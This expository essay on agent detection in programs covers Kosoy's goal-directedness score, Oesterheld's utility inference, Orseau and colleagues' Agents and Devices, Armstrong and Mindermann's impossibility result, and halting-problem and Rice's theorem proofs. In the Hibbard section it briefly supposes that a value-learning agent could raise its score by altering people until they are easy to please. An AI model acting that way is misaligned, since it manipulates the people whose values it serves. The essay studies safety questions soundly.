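# Detecting agents inside programs, why no algorithm can always do it, and which approximations are tractable

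## What it means to look for an agent in a program

Agent detection is a problem on the border between theoretical computer science and agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that asks what an agent is. A detector is an algorithm that takes a program that computes how a world evolves and reports whether the program contains an agent. The world may be a grid of cells, a corridor with a mouse in it or, in principle, a planet with people on it. An agent is, roughly, a part of the world that chooses its actions because of their consequences. The code need not label anything "mouse" or "person", and the bits that make up the mouse may lie among millions that make up the walls.

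One reason to want an agent detector is value learning, the attempt to give machines goals derived from human preferences. A machine with a good model of the world still has to find the humans in it. Economics and game theory offer little help because they take the agents and their utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) as given. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) points out that a purely physical world doesn't come with these specified, so somebody has to say which objects are agents and what their utility functions are. The other reason is safety. The research group Dovetail regards agents as dangerous, and in *Defining agents* it wants a formal criterion for determining whether an AI system is or contains one. It expects that finding an agent would also mean finding where its world model and values are.

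### Environment programs and mixtures of them

An environment program takes actions and returns observations. Bill Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) uses the notation U(q, a₁…aₜ) = o₁…oₜ, which means that when the interpreter U runs program q on the actions a₁ to aₜ, the program returns the observations o₁ to oₜ. A detector looks for agents inside the program, not for whoever sends the actions from outside.

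For example, a mouse starts in cell 0 of a corridor with five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The observer's action puts cheese in a cell, the mouse moves by at most one cell, and the observation is the mouse's new position. If the mouse heads for the cheese, the actions 3, 3, 1 produce the observations 1, 2, 1. An environment program may also be random, in which case it assigns a probability to each history. Hibbard's example is a program that emits 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the observer does. The observations 1, 0, 1 then have probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

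Usually nobody knows the program, only a history of actions and observations. Ray Solomonoff's remedy, which Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, extends from passive prediction to acting agents, is to keep every program that fits the history and to weight each by its simplicity:

ξ(o₁…oₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all q with U(q, a₁…aₜ) = o₁…oₜ

Here ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Suppose only three programs fit, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8:2:1. If an agent runs only in the 12-bit program, the mixture gives a probability of 2/11, about 18%, that the world contains an agent. A detector therefore has to decide for each program whether it contains an agent, and the full mixture has infinitely many programs.

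The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine, or programming language. A prefix of l bits can make the new machine emulate the old one, and *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives the resulting constant as 2^(−l), which is about 10⁻³⁰ for a 100-bit prefix. In prediction, a long enough history usually outweighs this constant. More data helps less reliably in agent detection, because two programs can agree on every observation for ever while an agent runs in only one of them, and no data can then change their relative weights. The prior can also matter for action. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, plans with this mixture, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the result that AIXI never comes to act optimally under a badly chosen universal prior.

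### Hibbard's two-stage design

Hibbard's paper is an early and unusually explicit example of learning a world model first and then modelling the people in it. He wanted to avoid a circular problem in which learning human values requires a powerful AI, but a powerful AI must already have human values to be safe. His first-stage agent only learns. It observes people, their surroundings and their conversations with many separate human-level surrogate AI systems, then reports a model. The second-stage agent acts, using a utility function derived from that model.

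The model is a single stochastic program with finite memory instead of a mixture. Given a history h, the learner picks the program q that maximises P(h | q) · 4^(−|q|), where |q| is the length of q and P(h | q) is the probability that q produces h. Hibbard proves that a finite search finds this program. A program of some length n that lists the observations in a table produces h with probability 1, so it scores 4^(−n). Every program longer than n bits scores less, so the search only has to try the finitely many programs of at most n bits. Hibbard (2019), *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, later describes the agent as finitely but not practically computable.

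The table in this proof doesn't model people. A program that does beats the table only by being shorter, and one that is k bits shorter wins if it gives the history a probability above 4^(−k). For short histories, the table may well win.

In the second stage the designers supply an explicit list of the humans. For each human d on it, the acting agent puts a question to the modelled d, through the same language interface that the surrogates used, and asks for a value between 0 and 1 for d's recent experience. Because the model is random, the agent averages over the ways the exchange can go:

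u = Σ P(z″ | z′) w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

Here z′ stands for a history of the model's internal states, z″ for a continuation in which the modelled human answers within a time limit, and w(z″) for that answer. If the answer is 0.9 with probability 0.3 and 0.5 with probability 0.1, and otherwise no answer comes in time, the estimate is (0.27 + 0.05) / 0.4 = 0.8. Hibbard then corrects the method by having the modelled people, as they were when learning ended, explore and judge each possible future through a simulated display. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by altering people until they were easy to please.

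This design does not detect anyone. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) acknowledges that the method does not require anybody to understand how the model's execution explains human behaviour, and that "Humans do not know how to do that task." The design uses the list and the language interface instead of a detector, which is sensible when both are available. But it leaves out anyone who is not on the list, and parents or guardians have to answer on behalf of small children. It also assumes that each description will match something in the learned model. Hibbard's example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the model to contain something that corresponds to "John Smith". He concedes that a specification may match no variable in the model, or several. He thinks designers will probably be able to write specifications flexible enough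 to handle this, but he offers no procedure for checking that they have.

### Whether, where and what it wants

Someone looking for an agent in a program can ask whether there is one, where it is, and what it wants. Dovetail's statement of the task separates the first two questions and includes the third under "other measurements of its properties". Answering one question doesn't necessarily answer the others. Suppose the corridor program also draws a shadow of the mouse on a second row of cells. An observer who sees both shapes home in on the cheese has good grounds for thinking that an agent is at work, but still doesn't know that the mouse's code makes the choices and the shadow's code copies them. Even finding the mouse's code may not reveal the mouse's goal. If the cheese has always been in cell 4, "go to the cheese" and "go right" explain every move equally well.

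Oesterheld starts from the goal. He treats every finite pattern of cells at every time step of a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule) as a candidate agent, and uses a Bayesian score to measure how well each possible utility function explains it. A meaningless pattern should get a constant utility function, which prefers nothing to anything else, and so have no effect on the sum over candidates. This method doesn't need to determine separately whether there is an agent or where it is, but it has to consider an enormous number of candidates.

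To run an agent, a program must execute the agent's code, not just store it. Suppose a program holds the mouse's complete source code as a string but only prints 0 forever, without using the string. No step of this computation compares one move with another, and changing every letter of the string would leave the rest of the computation the same. If storage were enough, a program that writes out all bit strings in order (0, 1, 00, 01 and so on) would contain every agent that anyone could program, because each agent's code eventually appears in the list, and the criterion would be useless. Whether the code executes can depend on the observer. For example, a program may start its mouse only if the observer puts cheese in cell 2 at step 100, so it runs an agent under some sequences of actions but not others.

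### What an algorithm can settle, and how it can err

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program. For example, "Does it print a 1 within its first thousand steps?" is decidable because an algorithm can run any program for a thousand steps and check. The requirement that one algorithm work for every program matters because the question is trivially decidable for any single program. The right answer is either yes or no, so either an algorithm that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which.

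Without a time limit, whether a program ever prints a 1 is semi-decidable, which means that running the program will eventually confirm a yes but may never confirm a no. For example, a program could try all positive whole numbers x, y and z and print 1 when it finds x³ + y³ = z³. Mathematicians have proved that no such numbers exist, so the answer is no, but running the program would never establish this because it would run forever.

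A behavioural property of a program depends only on its inputs and outputs. For example, the programs "return 0" and "return x − x" share the behavioural property of returning 0 for every number x. A structural property depends on how the program computes its output. Performing a subtraction is a structural property that only "return x − x" has.

A false positive is a report of an agent where there is none. For example, a crude detector that searches a program's text for the mouse's source code will report an agent in the program that stores this code but only prints 0 forever. The same detector will give a false negative, a missed agent, on a program that runs the mouse translated into another programming language.

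### A planner and a lookup table

The mouse in the corridor program can be coded with either of two structures, a planner or a lookup table. The planner works out which cell each move (left, stay or right) would lead to, measures the distance from that cell to the cheese, and takes the move with the smallest distance. The lookup table has 25 rows, one for each combination of mouse and cheese positions, and the code reads the move from the matching row. Both versions produce the same observations whatever the observer does, so any behavioural criterion must classify them the same way. The working hypothesis in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a 2024 post from a project led by Alex Altair, is that an agent has a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. The planner meets this criterion in a very small way, but the lookup table does not.

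A planner and a lookup table with the same outputs can still be told apart by their length. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* derives the minimum number of bits needed for a table that stores every input and output, even with the best possible code for the entries. If the table has M entries and the i-th distinct entry occurs mᵢ times, the minimum is Σ mᵢ log₂(M/mᵢ). For the five-cell corridor, M is 50 and the minimum is about 204 bits, so a planner may be no shorter. For a thousand-cell corridor, the minimum is about 23 million bits, while the planner grows only by the few bits needed to write a larger number. A table whose rows are in a fixed order need not store its inputs, which reduces the second figure to about a million bits, still far longer than the planner.

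One commenter under that post thought the difference mostly doesn't matter, since computing a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. The author agreed for a table that covers every input that could ever arise. But when there are more possible inputs than the program can store, a table must fail on some of them, and knowing how the program works helps to predict what happens there. Hibbard's design is an example of this second case, because it involves asking modelled people about futures that nobody has observed, and a table of past observations has no rows for those.

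Ruling out a lookup table also does not show that a program plans. The mouse could follow the rule "compare the two positions and step towards the larger number if the cheese is there, otherwise towards the smaller, and stay if they are equal". This program is short, works in corridors of any length and never computes what a move would lead to. In the comments on John Wentworth (2022), *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Alex Flint describes the reverse difficulty, a program that repeatedly samples possible world models and adjusts its plan slightly for each one. It should arrive at the same plan as an agent with a separate world model, but its memory never holds a model that represents its overall beliefs, so a detector that looks for separate components would miss it.

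The natural first step is to choose a criterion for what counts as an agent, because without one a detector cannot be right or wrong. The second is to establish what any algorithm can decide. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding any non-trivial behavioural property of programs, although Wentworth cautions that real agents and real worlds are not arbitrary programs. The next step is to count the candidates, reduce their number, and set bounds on time, memory and program length. If the search is still too large, it helps to restrict the kind of program, for instance to causal models or finite automata. Hidden agents need separate treatment after that, since encryption can defeat a detector that works well on unencrypted code. The last step is to test detectors on programs whose builders know what they put inside.

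## Writing a criterion for agents

A detector has to turn the phrase "chooses its actions because of their consequences" into a calculation. At least three proposals give formulas for this. Each formula produces a number, so a detector that answers yes or no also needs a threshold. Each also has to assume that an agent is fairly good at getting what it wants, because otherwise any behaviour would fit any goal.

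### How rarely a random policy does as well

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, rate a program by how seldom a random policy would match its results. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each history of observations. If G is the program under test, ⌜G⌝ its source code and G* the policy it carries out, the score is

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log₂ Pr [ L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(⌜G⌝, G*, ζ) ], with π drawn at random from ξ

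The baseline ξ is a probability distribution over policies, and π is a policy drawn from it. The loss function L assigns lower numbers to better outcomes, and ζ is a prior over hypotheses about the world. L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) is the expected loss under ζ if the program followed π instead of its own policy. Calculating it requires knowing which computations the world runs, and Kosoy and Appel use a construction called the bridge transform for this. The probability in the formula is the chance that a policy drawn from ξ does at least as well as the candidate's, and each halving of that probability adds one bit to g.

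Suppose a program makes three choices, each between two options, and observes nothing in between. It has eight possible policies, and the baseline treats them equally. If only the candidate's policy reaches the goal, the share is 1/8 and g is 3 bits. If one other policy also reaches it, the share is 2/8 and g is 2 bits. If the candidate misses the goal, all eight policies do at least as well and g is 0.

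We can score the mouse in the corridor the same way. It starts in cell 0 and makes three moves (left, stay or right), so there are 27 possible sequences. A move into the wall leaves it where it is. If its goal is to be at the cheese after the third move and the cheese is in cell 3, only one sequence succeeds and g is log₂ 27, about 4.75 bits. If the cheese is in cell 2, four sequences succeed and g is only about 2.75 bits, even though the mouse is just as competent.

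This definition takes the loss function as given. To find out what a program wants, Kosoy reversed the calculation in a talk on PreDCA, her proposal for a machine that identifies its user and adopts the user's goals. With a utility function U, which is a loss function with the sign changed, her rule is

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U) + g(G | U))

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A utility function gets more weight if it is short and if the candidate serves it unusually well. If two utility functions both give g = 3 and one is 4 bits shorter, the shorter one gets 2⁴ = 16 times the weight. The longer one would need g = 7 to have equal weight.

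The same two quantities also give a score for whether G is an agent at all, which is the largest value of g(G | U) − K(U) over all utility functions U. Subtracting K(U) is meant to exclude utility functions tailored to G. For example, a stone does perfectly on a utility function that rewards being exactly that stone, but such a function has to contain a full description of the stone, which makes K(U) large.

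Whether the subtraction works depends on the baseline. Suppose a program makes a million binary choices and its policy takes 10,000 bits to describe. A utility function tailored to it, "1 for exactly these choices, otherwise 0", is also about 10,000 bits long. If the baseline makes every choice by coin toss, only one policy in 2^1,000,000 does as well, so g is a million and the score is about 990,000. Almost any program that runs for long enough would then count as an agent whose goal is to behave as it does.

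Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for ξ, which gives a policy with an n-bit description a weight of about 2^(−n). The share of policies that do at least as well as the candidate's includes the candidate's own policy, so it can't fall below about 2^(−10,000), and g can't rise much above 10,000. The made-to-measure goal then scores about zero. A 50-bit goal would score 600 − 50 = 550 if only a 2^(−600) share of policies did at least as well on it as the candidate's.

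A reader of Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) raised a difficult case for this kind of measure. A program that finds the best policy by brute force can be described by U plus a short search routine. If the routine takes 2,000 bits, describing the resulting policy takes only about 2,000 bits more than describing U, so g − K(U) stays below about 2,000 however thoroughly the program searches. A very strong optimiser may therefore get a modest score. Kosoy agreed and expects the version of the measure that ignores computing time to be only a toy model.

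The original framework also restricts the goals it can ascribe. Its monotonicity principle requires, roughly, that running more computations never makes an outcome worse. If an agent cares only about its own experiences of a red room and a green room, having neither experience must be the worst outcome. But people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. When a reader asked how the framework could then model humans, Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know". A 2025 revision, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, gives new definitions without this requirement.

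Kosoy was fairly optimistic that g is close to correct. She was less sure of the rule for P(U), which she described as her best guess after a short time thinking. She said that she would trust it more if somebody proved that it has the desired properties, such as that a very intelligent agent's goals are almost unambiguous in the long run.

### Which goal would explain this pattern of cells

Kosoy's score starts from a program with inputs and outputs, while Oesterheld starts from cells, with no boundaries between things. His world has countably many cells, each in one of finitely many states, and a fixed rule turns each state of the whole world into the next. A structure, written str, assigns states to a finite set of cells, and str@i means that this structure exists at time step i. A utility function u assigns a number to a whole history of the world, including the part before the structure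 existed.

Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem to get the probability that u is the structure's goal:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i)

P(u) is the prior plausibility of the goal, for which he suggests a simplicity prior. P(str@i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser trying to maximise u would put exactly this structure in place at step i. P(str@i) is the same probability averaged over all goals. Nobody actually chose the structure, and he admits that a purely physical world contains no "true intentions" to discover. He therefore treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "somebody whose goal was u chose this structure".

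For example, a patch of ten cells, each on or off, has 1,024 possible structures. Suppose there are only two possible goals, a constant utility of 0, with prior probability 0.9, and a utility of 1 if the lamp cell ends up on, with prior probability 0.1. A chooser with the constant goal picks any of the 1,024 structures with equal probability. A chooser who wants the lamp on picks equally among the structures that turn it on. If the observed structure is the only one that does, the posterior probability of the lamp goal is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,024), or about 99%. If it is one of 512 that do, the probability is only about 18%. This matches Oesterheld's remark that we don't usually credit an object with a desire to increase entropy (disorder), because entropy increases with or without the object.

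Because the rule treats goal and purpose as equivalent, it can attribute goals to objects that don't choose anything. It measures how well an object serves a purpose, and bait serves its purpose very well. In the corridor, cheese in cell 4 brings the mouse to cell 4. Somebody who wanted the mouse there would put the cheese there, so the rule gives the cheese some probability of having the goal "mouse in cell 4".

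Oesterheld needs these probabilities for a moral theory, preference utilitarianism, which says to satisfy preferences as far as possible. The value of a history h is

Σᵢ Σ_str@i Σ_u P(u | str@i) · u(h)

where the first sum runs over all time steps, the second over all structures in the world at that step and the third over all utility functions. The constant utility functions of meaningless structures are supposed to drop out of this sum, but strictly they do so only if the constants are zero. If a patch of cells gives probability 0.9 to "always 5" in one history and 0.2 in another, that goal alone adds 4.5 to the first total and 1 to the second.

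There are uncountably many utility functions, so the inner sum can converge only if all but countably many of them have probability zero. Solomonoff's prior meets this condition because it gives no weight to uncomputable functions. The outer sums may diverge or depend on the order of their terms. Oesterheld partly fixes this by comparing two histories using the sum of the differences between their terms, which can give an answer even when both totals are infinite. The functions u and 2u also describe the same preferences, but 2u counts twice as much in the total. Oesterheld leaves this problem open.

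He calls the formalisation "incomputable in theory and practice" and points out that this also makes it hard to criticise. For example, trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the sum, but nobody can run the formula to check. The term P(str@i | u) is also not fully defined, because it depends on what a rational chooser would do, and decision theorists disagree about that.

### Goal-seeker or mechanism

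The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting a system's behaviour. The physical stance uses the laws of nature and the system's construction, while the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this distinction into a comparison between two predictors. One treats the system as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, and the other treats it as an agent, described by the function it optimises.

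Each side of the contest is a mixture, a weighted average of many models. M_d is the probability that the mixture of devices gives to the observed outputs, given the inputs, and M_g is the probability that the mixture of agents gives to them. With even prior odds, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The agents in the mixture are imperfect. An agent with goal u takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the formula averages over every ε from 0 to 1. If each step has exactly one best action out of A, and the system takes it in T⁺ of T steps, the average works out as

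π_u = 1 / [ (A−1)^(T−T⁺) · (T+1) · C(T, T⁺) ]

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. M_g is the weighted sum of π_u over all the goals under consideration. For devices, Orseau and colleagues learn the frequency of each action separately in each context, where a context is what the device can react to. A context that occurs T_c times, with action a taken T_{c,a} times, contributes the factor (A−1)! · ∏ₐ T_{c,a}! / (T_c + A − 1)!, and M_d is the product of these factors.

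In the corridor, the mouse has three moves, so A = 3. The possible goals are "go to the cheese" and "go right", with weight ½ each, and a device reacts only to which side the cheese is on. The mouse moves right four times, from cell 0 to the cheese in cell 4. Under either goal, this path has probability 1/5, so M_g = 1/5. For the device mixture, M_d = 2!·4!/6! = 1/15. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore 3/4.

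Now somebody moves the cheese to cell 0 and the mouse walks back. "Go to the cheese" has been right all eight times and assigns the whole walk probability 1/9, so M_g is at least 1/18. The device mixture had to learn separately what happens when the cheese is on the left, so M_d falls to 1/225. The probability of an agent rises to at least 93%, because a goal that still predicts correctly in a new situation becomes more probable relative to a rule that has to be learned case by case.

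Orseau and colleagues tested their criterion by steering a triangle through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each of the four possible goals was to reach one of the balloons. A device could react to its own last move and to the kind of cell in front of it, so there were 24 contexts and about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each mixture's probability, so a lower number is a better prediction, and the odds can be calculated from the difference between the numbers.

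| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 3 × 10⁸ to 1 for device |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 10¹¹ to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 for agent |
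| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

The detour to the blue balloon gave stronger evidence of an agent than the direct walk to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, and Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty made up for the wasted steps.

The random walk shows a weakness of comparing only two descriptions. Guessing each of the four moves with probability ¼ would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either mixture. But the probabilities of the two descriptions must add up to 1, so the criterion reports a device with 92% confidence even though neither description explains anything about this path. A detector based on this criterion should also check that the winning description beats uniform guessing.

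The verdict depends on the observer's models, hence the paper's subtitle, "A Relative Definition of Agency". In lecture slides on measures of agency, Baltieri lists this dependence as a possible disadvantage of prediction-based methods, along with their inability to separate "real" from "as-if" agents. Orseau and colleagues deliberately do not separate the two. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive when it plays without search, but "it wants to win" describes its play far more briefly than a list of its weights does. Like any behavioural criterion, this one gives the planner mouse and the lookup-table mouse the same score. Baltieri contrasts prediction-based methods with causal ones, which treat agency as intrinsic to the system.

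Orseau and colleagues also describe a universal version, in which the devices are all the computable ones and a device with a description of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ). This makes the comparison between agents and devices less informative. If a general planning program takes c bits, any agent with a goal of ℓ bits is also a device of about c + ℓ bits. M_d is therefore always at least about 2^(−c) · M_g, so the odds for an agent never exceed about 2^c, however long the observation lasts.

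Switching to a prior that also penalises long computations greatly weakens this limit but creates the opposite problem. The new prior penalises devices for their computing time but does not penalise agents for their planning, so everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by doubling the length penalty on goals, from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). They offer this only as an example and do not derive the factor of two.

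### Behaviour fits every goal

An observer who doesn't know how rational a person is has to infer both what the person wants and how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so further observation cannot help.

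Every reward function is compatible with every policy π, because there is a planner that ignores its reward function and always returns π. For example, the mouse that walks to the cheese may want to starve but have a planner that always makes it walk to the cheese.

This matters to anyone who wants to act on the inferred goals. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that for every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret. This is because a policy's regrets under R and −R add up to the difference between the best and worst achievable total rewards. If total rewards under R range from −10 to 10 and a helper's policy achieves 4, its regret is 6 under R and 14 under −R.

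Simplicity looks like the natural way out, since a planner that ignores its input seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't help. They construct three degenerate pairs from π:

- the planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other;
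- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

Each degenerate pair needs only a few more bits than π. No compatible pair can be much shorter than π, because applying p to R produces π. So if π takes 1,000 bits, the degenerate pairs take perhaps 1,020, and a sensible pair can't take much less than 1,000. This argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, one in which such operations are short to write. Otherwise, a language could be designed to write the true pair as a single symbol.

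The same method reverses any sensible interpretation. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. A mouse that likes cheese and plans well makes the same moves as a mouse that hates cheese and plans to get what it hates, and the two descriptions differ in length by one operation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is usually longer than the degenerate ones, and they offer arguments for this but no proof. A sensible account of a human has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and even with themselves when the order of the questions changes. Armstrong and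 Mindermann conclude that the sensible pair contains information that the policy does not. The conjecture is doubtful for the mouse. In a long corridor, "measure the distances and take the smallest" is probably close to the shortest description of its policy, so the sensible pair and the degenerate ones would be roughly equally long. But the impossibility result does not depend on the conjecture, since simplicity cannot pick out the true goal if the pairs are equally simple.

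Kosoy rejects the conclusion that observers cannot ascribe a utility function from behaviour alone. In an earlier definition, she calls a policy goal-directed to degree g if every policy that does at least as well takes at least g more bits to describe than the goal and the beliefs behind it combined. A reward function that lists the policy's actions is about as long as the policy, so it gives a g of about zero. A constant reward doesn't give a high g either, because even the simplest policy does equally well. The criterion avoids the degenerate pairs because it measures how much shorter the goal is than the behaviour it explains, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann compare the total lengths of pairs.

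The reversed mouse also fails. If it hated cheese, its walk to the cheese would be the worst possible result, every other policy would do at least as well, and g would be zero. But this works because the score ignores perverse planners and assumes that an agent does well by its own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann say observers have to bring this kind of assumption about the planner with them. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient. They think people already share some, since people often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational. Oesterheld makes a similar assumption with an approximately rational chooser, as do Orseau and colleagues with mostly correct agents.

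The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. Suppose the mouse starts in cell 0 with four moves, the cheese is in cell 4, and the mouse always stops in cell 3. It may want to get as near to the cheese as possible and misjudge the distance, or it may want to be next to the cheese. Of the 81 sequences of moves, 6 end at least as near as cell 3, and 5 end exactly in cell 3. With random moves as the baseline, the first goal gets 3.75 bits and the second 4.02. If "next to the cheese" takes 8 bits more to write down, one trial favours "as near as possible". But every further trial adds at least 0.26 bits to the second goal's lead in g, so after 31 trials the rule for P(U) favours "next to the cheese", even if the mouse is only misjudging the distance. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the same failure in methods that treat human errors as random noise.

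A wrong model of the planner can also make the criterion miss an agent altogether. Orseau and colleagues used an agent model that allows the goal to change along the way to score the triangle that changed its target. Without that allowance, the agent score was 92.14 against 64.49 for the device, and the triangle would have been classified as a device.

A detector that can read the environment program can use the code as well as the behaviour. The planner mouse's code computes a distance for each move, which rules out the planner that ignores its reward function, since that planner contains no such step. But the code takes the move with the smallest distance, which fits both a mouse that dislikes distance and plans well and one that likes distance and plans perversely. To choose between them, the detector needs a convention that the mouse wants whatever its code selects for. This convention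 is easy to apply to a mouse, but a person's code may select for one thing in one place and for its opposite in another.

Even a good score may not identify a single goal. Kosoy conjectured that the utility function of a sufficiently intelligent policy is essentially unique. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggested changing the utility of situations that the policy never reaches, such as a strange position in Go, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated is false. The policy stays optimal if the utility is set to zero after any action it never takes. This matters for value learning because a machine that acts on someone's inferred goals may create situations that the person has never been in.

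### What no algorithm can compute

All three criteria rely on a measure of simplicity, K(U), that an algorithm can approach only from above. The algorithm runs all short programs in parallel, and whenever one of them computes U, that program's length is an upper limit on K(U). It can't rule out that a shorter program, still running, will also compute U. The rule for P(U) uses the difference between two such lengths, and upper limits on both don't determine the difference. In the example with odds of 16 to 1, finding a description of the losing function that is 5 bits shorter would change the odds to 2 to 1 in its favor.

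Solomonoff's mixture has the opposite problem, because an algorithm can approach it only from below, by adding the weight of each program that has finished. The posterior probability in the universal version of *Agents and Devices* is a ratio of two such mixtures, so the calculation never gives a guaranteed margin of error.

| Criterion | What no algorithm can compute | What becomes computable with finite lists |
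|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's g and the rule for P(U) | K(U); ξ and ζ if they are simplicity priors; the best U among all utility functions | g for one loss function, a finite time horizon and explicit finite tables for ξ and ζ |
| Oesterheld's sum | P(u) under Solomonoff's prior; the infinite sums over goals, structures and times | The posterior for a few goals, once somebody defines P(str@i given u) |
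| *Agents and Devices* | M_d and M_g over all computable devices and goals | The whole gridworld version |

Computing g exactly by listing every policy is possible in principle, but it becomes impractical as the number of choices grows. If a program makes three binary choices and gets a one-bit observation after each of the first two, its policy has to fix 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices, so there are 128 policies. If the program makes 20 choices, its policy has to fix 2²⁰ − 1, a little over a million, and there are far too many policies to list, since their number has more than 300,000 digits. Sampling random policies gives a usable estimate as long as g is small. At g = 40, plain sampling would need about a trillion policies before the first one matched the candidate.

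The gridworld criterion takes far less computation because its lists are short. Once the grid is solved for each of the four goals, testing a path of T steps with 50 values of ε takes a number of operations roughly proportional to 50 × 4 × T. But the criterion can only recognise an agent that wants one of four balloons.

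## Why no algorithm can decide the question for every program

An algorithm can compute some agent scores exactly, given a short list of goals and a finite record of behaviour. Detecting agents inside programs is harder, because a program can run forever and may start running an agent at the hundredth step, at the trillionth or never. No algorithm can give the right answer for every program. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, proves this for behavioural criteria, such as "responds as if an agent were inside". Structural criteria, such as "some part of the computation is an agent", need a separate proof.

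### The halting problem

Both proofs start from the halting problem, which is to decide, given a program and its input, whether the program ever stops. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, uses it to explain why no perfect virus detector can exist. Evans first shows why two obvious methods of deciding whether a program stops fail. The first method runs the program for a million steps and answers "never stops" if it is still running, but some programs stop at step 1,000,001. The second watches for a repeated configuration, meaning that the memory and the current instruction are the same as at an earlier step. A deterministic program that repeats a configuration will loop forever, but a program that writes one 0 after another into unlimited memory also runs forever without repeating one.

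Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose an algorithm H could. We could then write a program C that runs H on C's own source code and does the opposite of H's answer. If H returns "stops", C loops forever, and if H returns "never stops", C stops. H gives the wrong answer for C in both cases, so H can't exist.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that C can use its own source code. For any program with two inputs, there is a one-input program that does the same thing with its own description as the first input (Franco and Gershenson, 2026, *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*).

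Once one question is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction. For example, a question is undecidable if an algorithm for it could be used to solve the halting problem.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that every non-trivial behavioural property of programs is undecidable. A property is trivial if every program has it or no program does.

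For the proof, suppose that an algorithm D decides some non-trivial behavioural property. Let Silent be a program that runs forever without producing any output, and assume that Silent lacks the property. (If Silent has it, the same proof works for the opposite property, which D also decides once we swap its answers.) Since the property is non-trivial, at least one program has it. Call that program Model. To find out whether some program A stops on some input i:

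1. Write a new program T that first runs A on i, ignores the result, and then does whatever Model does.
2. Give the source code of T to D, without running T.
3. If D answers that T has the property, conclude that A stops on i. Otherwise conclude that it doesn't.

If A stops, T produces the same outputs as Model, so T has the property. If A never stops, T produces nothing, like Silent, so T lacks the property. D's answer about T would therefore show whether A stops, so D would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

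The theorem applies to behavioural criteria for agents. One such criterion is that, for every sequence of cheese positions, the observations are those of a mouse that heads for the cheese. The corridor program meets this criterion and Silent does not, so no algorithm can decide which programs meet it. The proof works whether Model is the planner or the lookup table, because it uses only Model's outputs.

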